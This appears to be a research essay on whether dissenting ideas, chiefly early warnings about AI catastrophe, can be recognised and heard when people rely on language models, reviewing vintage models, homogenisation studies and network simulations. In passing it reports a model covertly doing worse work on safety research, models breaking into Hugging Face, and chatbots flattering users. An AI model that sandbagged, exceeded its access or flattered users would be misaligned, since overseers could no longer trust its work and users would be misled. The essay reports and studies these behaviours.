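Someone who can't judge an idea may ask a model what the experts think of it. Models can report expert opinion fairly well even in a field where the experts disagree. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tested this on high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the cause for decades.

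The team collected 179,538 papers from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 in all. A model scored each paper from 0 to 5 on its support for each of nine rival mechanisms, and 5,446 papers supported at least one. The results matched much of what specialists already knew, such as how the older explanation lost its dominance after new superconductors appeared in the late 1980s. The results changed little when the team reworded the instructions, and changed most when it switched to a different model.

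An obscure correct paper would have had almost no chance of affecting this picture. The team gave the model only the most cited tenth of each year's papers. In part of the analysis, they also multiplied each paper's score by its number of citations, so a paper with 1,000 citations counted a hundred times as much as an otherwise similar one with ten. This is a reasonable way to find out what a field believes. Cheng and colleagues say that it can't settle which theory is true, and that having few papers behind it doesn't make a mechanism wrong.

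A survey of AI research made this way in 2005 would have missed Yudkowsky, because his essays were on websites and mailing lists. It would have reported the consensus accurately, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge whether his argument was right.

### Talkie

None of these tests shows how a model would have judged the argument before it became respectable. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 2005 doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested that kind of instruction on nine models with 470 forecasting questions and found that it didn't reproduce real ignorance. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that later knowledge is especially hard to suppress when it is indirectly connected to the question. Further training on old texts doesn't reliably remove that knowledge either, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*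 (2025).

The alternative is a vintage language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. The best-known is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases.

The team had difficulty keeping later text out of talkie's training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a 1925 text may come with a preface from 1960. The team built a filter to catch such cases, but an earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. The released version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

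Even so, when asked about a second world war, talkie answered that one was unlikely. It wrote that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and that nations were turning to peaceful pursuits, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. It also warned that Europe was full of "inflammable materials" and named China and Japan as one possible flashpoint. The hope that nations had had enough of war was common in the period its training data covers, and talkie put that hope before the warning. The leaked facts evidently didn't affect this answer, so a test for leaks can't rely on one obvious question.

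A historian who tested talkie found that the date its training text ends doesn't determine the period it answers from. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 copies of the model were asked what year it was, the median answer was about 1860. One reply named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, as president. The model had learned from a century of print and could answer as if from any point in that century.

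### Testing the argument on a model from 2005

Demis Hassabis has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Recognising a good idea should be easier than having one, so a similar test for concern about AI catastrophe would be less demanding. It would give a model trained only on text up to about 2005 the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, and ask it to estimate how likely the argument is to be right. Nobody appears to have published such a test, though models with suitable training cutoffs exist.

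He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a chat model for every year from 1999 to 2024, mainly for research on financial forecasting. The 2005 model seems free of leaked information about later presidents, since it filled in "George W." for every election it was tested on from 2008 onwards. *DatedGPT* (2026) covers each year from 2013, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces the model TypewriterLM.

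| Model | Training text ends | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, by He and colleagues | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Roughly 1.5 to 2 billion |
| DatedGPT | Every year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion |

The 2005 model is too weak for the job. In a standard test of following instructions, a judge preferred its answers to those of another small model only 13 per cent of the time. The other model had learned from about 31 times as much text. A better 2005 model is feasible. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes models trained only on text from before a set date, with up to 4 billion parameters, that perform nearly as well as ordinary models of similar size. Clean text is also much easier to collect from 2005 than from 1930, because text from 1930 has to be scanned from paper. But most text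 from 2005 is still in copyright, and talkie's makers chose 1930 partly to avoid that problem.

The test would need other warnings besides the one about AI. Giving Yudkowsky's argument a 60 per cent chance of being right would not be impressive if the model gave every alarm of the period 60 per cent. The main experiments in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* show how easily a test can pass something worthless. One common check on a simplified model of a physical system is whether it predicts its own future. A "model" that turned every state into zero passed this check on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because zero is easy to predict.

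A sound version of the experiment might go like this:

1. Train the model on text up to the end of 2004, leaving out the essays by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their circle, so that it meets the argument for the first time in the test.
2. Collect several dozen warnings from that period whose outcome was then unknown. Ivor van Heerden's about the New Orleans levees came true in 2005. Warnings that oil production was about to peak and bring down industrial society did not. The millennium bug won't do, because by 2004 everyone knew how it had turned out.
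3. Rewrite all the warnings in the same plain style and at the same length, since a model may recognise an author from the text.
4. Show each warning with no name, with its real author's name and qualifications, and with those of an invented professor.
5. Ask for the probability of specific claims, and compare the answers for warnings that came true with the answers for those that failed.

One of the best controls is Yudkowsky's own failed forecast of planet-destroying nanotechnology by 2010. He wrote it in much the same style as his warning about AI, so a model that rates the two equally is probably responding to something other than the argument.

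The researchers should choose the warnings from newspapers, journals and websites of the time before looking up what happened, so that they don't repeat Clarke and Eddy's mistake of starting from famous successes. They can't yet score the whole AI argument, but they can score parts of it, such as the claim that a program with a harmless goal might break into other computers.

A lower rating with Yudkowsky's name attached wouldn't necessarily be prejudice, because qualifications are some evidence when a judge can't verify every step. Comparing how often the professors and amateurs of 2004 were right in the other warnings would show how much weight qualifications deserve. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable if the professors were right twice as often, but the model should have ignored qualifications if the professors were right no more often than the amateurs.

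The model could also fail only because it was too small to follow any argument of this length. Levine and colleagues address this with a "modern twin", a model with the same design that learns from recent text. If the twin also failed to separate good warnings from bad ones on subjects it knew well, readers could conclude nothing about 2005 from the experiment.

Turning the model into a chatbot creates another difficulty. Talkie's makers used etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides for the first stage of chat training, but then had Claude grade the answers, which they admit made the model somewhat modern. A grader with its own opinions about AI would be a serious problem in this experiment. Researchers could avoid it by skipping the chat training and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "this argument is sound" and "this argument is mistaken" after each warning. Coefficient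 Giving and Anthropic supported the work on talkie. If either paid for this experiment, the team should publish the warnings and the scoring rule before training anything, because both have a stake in the result.

The evidence so far suggests that a model trained on text up to 2005 would give the majority view, as talkie did on the war. But most experts of the time ignored the dissenters' argument, so the training data would contain few rebuttals. If the data included the dissenters' essays, most of the text on the subject would come from people who accepted the argument, and the model might produce the same view for that reason alone. Training the model both with and without those essays would show how much difference they make.

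Researchers could put the same argument to yearly models like those in *DatedGPT*, from 2013 to 2024, and see when the rating rises. If it rises only in the models trained on the open letters of 2023, the models were following the experts' reputations. If it rises earlier, when technical papers were accumulating but few prominent scientists had spoken out, the models may have been responding to the reasons.

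## Whether a small dissenting group could still be heard through AI systems

Even if a language model had rated the dissenters' argument fairly in 2005, they would still have needed readers, recruits, allies and money. They found these through mailing lists, blogs, conferences and a best-selling book. A group starting today would work in an AI-mediated environment, where people find, read, judge and write about ideas largely through AI systems. The table lists the stages of the earlier route.

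| Stage | What AI makes easier | What AI makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the idea down | Drafting, criticism and translation | Keeping the unusual reasons that make the argument distinctive |
| Being found | Explaining the idea to anyone who asks about it | Reaching people who don't know to ask, and standing out among fluent posts |
| Recruiting | Answering a newcomer's objections patiently | Bringing newcomers into contact with one another |
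| Winning a respected ally | Finding mistakes before the ally does | Getting a busy person to read a stranger's message |
| Raising money | Needing less of it | Showing donors that good work took skill |
| Being ready when events arrive | Producing research and advice quickly | Offering something that rivals can't produce just as quickly |

Researchers have measured some of the effects in the first two rows. The evidence for the other rows comes mostly from simulations, small experiments and comparison with the history.

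### Writing the idea down

With AI, a few people with no budget can now get a draft criticised within minutes and translated into twenty languages the same afternoon. The danger is that this help will make their argument more like everyone else's.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people with essays by five leading language models on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from *Boston Review* forums. The paper counted an argument as unique if no other essay from the same group in that debate made substantially the same one. In the newspaper debates, 65 per cent of people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3 per cent of the models'. In the longer essays, the figures were 79 and 18 per cent.

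One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models recommended that people keep up basic hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, but others wrote about religious purification, differences between cultures, and the futility of trying to control life in the suburbs.

This comparison probably makes people look more varied than they usually are. The models received only the question, whereas editors invited the human writers, and an editor planning a debate looks for contributors who will disagree.

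Another part of the study is closer to a dissenter's situation. The researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, with a sketch of the writer's background and tone, and asked for an essay from that point of view. In debates where several writers shared a main argument, 41 per cent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with only 18 per cent when a model wrote on their behalf. People tended to support their case with a particular event or a concrete remedy, while models tended to use general principles and careful qualifications.

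Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter depends on concrete cases, such as the network that was supposed to recognise tanks but learned to recognise the weather. A model asked to improve a draft of the chapter might have kept the conclusion but replaced the tank example with a sentence about unintended consequences. Readers would have found it harder to object to that version, but they would also have been less likely to remember it.

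Studies of people working with AI suggest a milder effect than these comparisons do. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites a review by de Rooij and Biskjaer that combined 19 studies and found that AI use made people's ideas slightly more alike. A determined dissenter can reject a model's suggestions. The greater loss may be among people who have no settled view yet and would have reached an unusual idea by working through a draft alone.

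### Being found

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how many different claims a reader would see when asking language models about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics and split the answers into 70 million claims. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of a model's claims that make point *i*, their measure of diversity is exp(−Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln *p*<sub>i</sub>). A model that makes ten points equally often scores 10. A model that makes one point 90% of the time and another 10% of the time scores only about 1.4, because readers will seldom see the second point.

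The diversity of answers had risen over three years in most families of models. But the first 40 pages of a Google search, used as a simple baseline, were still at least 19 per cent more diverse than the answers of the best model, GPT-5. Models that looked up web pages before answering gave more diverse answers than those relying on their training, and larger models gave less diverse ones than smaller models.

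The measure counts both true and false claims, so a higher score is not always better for the reader. Wright and colleagues also used only topics with a reasonably developed Wikipedia page, which leaves out obscure ideas. For five of the eight countries they checked, the models' claims about local subjects matched the English Wikipedia more than the local-language one. Dissenters who publish only in a less widely used language may therefore be at a further disadvantage.

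A view can be in a model's training data and still almost never appear in its answers. If 2 per cent of what people have written on a question supports a minority view, a system that gave views in proportion would offer it to one person in 50, while one that always gave the most common answer would never offer it. *Epistemic Subordination* (Abiri and Towfigh, 2026) describes minority ways of thinking as "not censored but absorbed". The paper makes a legal argument, mainly about cultures and languages, and does not measure how often this happens to dissenting theories.

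Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, give two examples of how little models' answers can vary. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but leading models gave Euclid's every time when asked ten times for one. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, models named about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish what a model offers by default from what a user can get by asking for alternatives.

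Asking for alternatives works fairly well. When Kim and colleagues told the five models to make their essays as different as possible, the models together produced 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made and 68 per cent of those that only one person had made. A reader who has heard of instrumental convergence can therefore get a clear explanation of it and spend an hour putting objections to a chatbot. In 2005 that reader would have had to find a mailing list, with no guarantee of a reply.

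People can't ask about an idea they don't know exists. Several of MIRI's larger donors first found the organization through Harry Potter fan fiction, which they weren't reading to learn about AI. Someone who gets a direct answer to each question comes across fewer ideas by accident. The answer may also hide disagreement, an error that Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a "consensus illusion".

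Forums have a different problem, because AI has made fluent writing easy to produce. Suppose a forum receives 100 long posts a month, five of which deserve careful reading. If writing well takes effort, perhaps only those five and ten others are well written. A moderator who reads only the well-written posts finds all five by reading 15. Now suppose AI makes all 100 posts fluent and adds 900 fluent but worthless ones. A moderator who picks 15 of the 1,000 at random has a 93 per cent chance of missing all five.

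Moderators would need another way to choose posts. An AI filter that passed 80 per cent of the good posts and 5 per cent of the rest would leave about 54, four of them good, which is few enough for moderators to read. But the filter may be biased against unusual arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, of the kinds developers use to train and grade models, and all six tended to rank essays with common arguments above essays with unique ones. Moderators could instead favour authors they already know, but this would protect established members and shut out unknown writers.

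These numbers are invented, and it is hard to find good measurements of how much AI text reaches forums and what it displaces. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reports that writing on Reddit and in scientific papers has become less varied in style, and links this to the use of language models. Uniform style makes a careful essay harder to recognise at a glance, but it doesn't show that readers are missing good arguments.

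### Recruits, allies and money

A convincing explanation may not be enough to recruit someone. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) distinguishes ideas that people can pick up from one contact, such as news, from ideas they accept only after hearing them from several. News spreads fastest when everyone is in contact with everyone else, though a single central source can also spread it well. Ideas that people need to hear from several contacts spread best in clusters of people who know one another, because a newcomer to a cluster soon hears them from several members.

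People seem likely to need to hear from several others who believe AI might kill everyone before they accept it themselves, since accepting it could damage their reputation. LessWrong provided a group of such people. A chatbot is more like a central source, and ten conversations with it do not amount to hearing from ten people. It may persuade more newcomers than the old LessWrong essays did but leave them not knowing anyone else who shares the belief, though it can tell them where to find others who do.

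Eminent allies and forum moderators are hard to reach for similar reasons. If a professor receives hundreds of polished theories a month, a polished message from a stranger is no longer worth opening. A group with a proof or a calculation is better off than before, because the professor can have a machine check it. But a group whose case depends on judgement, as the early case for concern about AI mostly did, will need a personal introduction even more than earlier groups did.

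A small dissenting group should need less money at the start, because AI could now cheaply do some of the work that Peter Thiel's first donation paid for. But its opponents can buy the same help at the same price, so AI helps a small group catch up with a larger one only where the small group lacked labour. Official access and a good reputation are still hard to get, and large experiments are still expensive.

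Critics of AI companies also have to buy much of their AI help from the companies they criticise. They have reason to check its work, since GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. A small group that couldn't detect this could publish weak results and blame its own idea rather than the AI.

The last stage was having a plan ready when a shock came, as the people behind the early research agendas did in 2023. After the next shock, any group will be able to send ministers a competent plan within a day, and hundreds probably will. Ministers will probably turn to people they already trust, which favours groups that spent the years between shocks meeting officials.

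### Zollman's network model

If everyone consults the same few AI systems, a whole field may also give up on a good idea too soon. In an earlier paper, Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, showed how this can happen to sensible researchers who share their results honestly. His model, which he adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works like this:

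1. Doctors can choose an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse.
2. Each starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment seems better.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.
4. They repeat this until everyone has given up the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

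Using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so once everyone has gone back to the old treatment, the group can never correct a mistake about the new one.

Zollman illustrates this with four researchers. C and D think the new treatment is probably better, so they try it. It is better, but each has a 40 per cent chance of getting a misleading result, and both do. All four researchers then hear both results.

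| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 |

Everyone is now below one half, so the group permanently abandons the better treatment. This happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If D had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have continued. By the same figures, if she then kept working alone, she would have a one in three chance of never giving up, in which case her results would eventually show that the treatment worked.

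Zollman then simulated small groups connected in different ways. Groups in a ring, where each person sees only two neighbours, found the better treatment most often but took longest. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else were the fastest and least reliable. A "wheel", a ring with one member everybody can see, was in between on both speed and reliability.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the effect is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. With six researchers, raising the new treatment's success rate to 51 per cent cut the ring's advantage to about two percentage points, and at 53 per cent the advantage disappeared. Larger groups and more data also reduced it. They conclude that cutting communication is poor general advice, because in easy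 cases it only slows people down. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that mechanisms that preserve variety can also keep a field from agreeing on a correct theory.

In 2005, the danger of AI was the kind of hard problem where isolation might help, since few researchers studied it and they had hardly any data. The insularity that critics dislike in the AI safety community may have protected its central idea when almost every expert dismissed it, though insularity would have protected a mistaken idea just as well.

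### A shared adviser

A chatbot that everybody consults resembles the member at the centre of Zollman's wheel. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a similar arrangement in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Each of 100 research teams makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about its method, and the value of each decision depends on several others. In each round, a team copies a more successful neighbour, tries a change of its own or asks an AI adviser. The adviser covers ten of the decisions and recommends the choices that the most successful team is currently making on them.

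The adviser reduced the variety of methods by 25 per cent on average. It brought quick improvements at first, but many communities then settled on a good method and stopped looking for a better one. It helped in the long run if the ten decisions had little to do with the other ten and teams did not ask too often. When the two halves were closely linked, advice that suited the best team often didn't suit anyone else, and heavy use left the community worse off than it would have been without AI. Teams that could judge only a few decisions for themselves gained most, which is encouraging for small groups of outsiders.

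Varying the advice at random among the top tenth of teams did not solve the problem of linked decisions, but fitting it to each team's situation did. When teams asked for this fitted advice only occasionally, it preserved or slightly increased variety. But the adviser giving it knew exactly which single change would help each team most, which Fazelpour and colleagues call highly idealised.

Real chatbots differ from both simulations. Zollman's simulated doctors share data, whereas a chatbot often passes on only a conclusion. That may be worse because, as in an informational cascade, the user can't tell how little evidence supports the conclusion. Chatbots also give different people different answers, and some flatter their users. A chatbot that told every user their theory was brilliant would preserve a lot of dissent, but most of those theories would be wrong.

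The most important difference is that evidence about AI can arrive even when nobody is looking for it. Zollman's group is stuck because only people who use the new treatment get evidence about it. Geologists had largely given up on continental drift when the US Navy funded sea-floor surveys for its own purposes. OpenAI wasn't trying to confirm Omohundro's argument when its models broke into Hugging Face. A shared adviser might have delayed recognition of either idea, but probably wouldn't have prevented it.

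### Minorities among AI agents and beside them

As AI agents interact more, a dissenting view may also have to spread among them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups of typically 24 agents. In each round, two agents met and each chose a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know that it belonged to a group, yet the whole group soon settled on one name.

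The researchers then added agents that always used the same alternative name. These agents had only a limited effect until their number passed a threshold, when everyone else switched to their name. This threshold depended on the model and on the name, since the agents adopted some names more readily than others. Earlier theoretical work had put such tipping points at 10 to 40 per cent of a population, and an experiment with people had found 25 per cent.

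This shows that a stubborn minority can change what AI agents do, but not that it can correct their mistakes. Neither name was truer or better than the other, and the stubborn agents won by repetition alone. Anyone who can run enough agents could spread a falsehood the same way. To test error correction, researchers could make one option better, give only the minority evidence of this, and see whether that minority needs fewer members to change the majority's choice than a minority without evidence.

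Other researchers have used AI to support a lone human dissenter. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who was in the minority. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader. In one condition, an AI system regularly questioned the majority's view. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

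The questioning made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. The private channel got juniors to participate more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied, although the researchers had designed it to protect them. A junior who uses such a channel has to watch the others discuss, and perhaps dismiss, an opinion the others think came from a machine. In an earlier experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," which suggests why open questioning helps more.

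David Krueger might have liked such company in Montreal in 2013. But these discussions were short, the participants were playing assigned roles, and people can feel better about a meeting without changing its outcome. People may also learn to ignore objections if a machine objects to everything.

### What 2026 tests

The warnings of September 2026, especially Jacob Coxon's post, spread very widely when AI was already in wide use. So AI systems do not stop every alarming message about AI, even one that criticises the companies that make these systems.

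However, the episode tests only the last stage of a dissenting view's path to being heard. By then the idea had textbooks, laboratories, rich donors and Nobel-level scientific prestige behind it, and Coxon's colleagues could confirm the post within days. Language models' answers did not present the idea as strange either, typically putting the risk of such a catastrophe at about 10 per cent. A view that experts reject and models rarely mention would have none of these advantages.

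A better test would follow ideas that are obscure now. Researchers could pick 50 minority claims from this year's journals and forums, including some that look foolish, and record each month how often AI systems mention them to people who ask general questions about the relevant subjects. They could also randomly assign volunteers to study a subject with either a chatbot or a search engine, and count how many of the claims each group came across. After several years, they could check whether the claims that turned out right had reached people sooner than the others.

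### Those who now dissent from the concern

People who think the danger of AI catastrophe is negligible face the same obstacles, and in some places they are already the minority. Most Americans see at least a moderate risk, and the largest funder of AI safety expects to spend over $1 billion in 2026. A student with a new argument that advanced AI will be easy to control may find that chatbots respond with the usual 10 per cent estimate of catastrophe, and that many of the fellowships go to people worried about the risk.

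The best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe are much better placed to be heard than Yudkowsky was in 2005. Yann LeCun has a Turing Award, and the founders of Mechanize have a company. Many researchers also give catastrophe a very low probability, so doubt is hardly a dissenting view among them. An unknown student is a fairer comparison to Yudkowsky in 2005.

AI systems may hide both extremes of expert opinion, because their estimates of the risk differ much less than researchers' do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a number is unlikely to learn that some experts would put the risk at zero and others would call catastrophe more likely than not. A developer could correct this without taking sides by having the system give the range of expert estimates and the best argument for each end.
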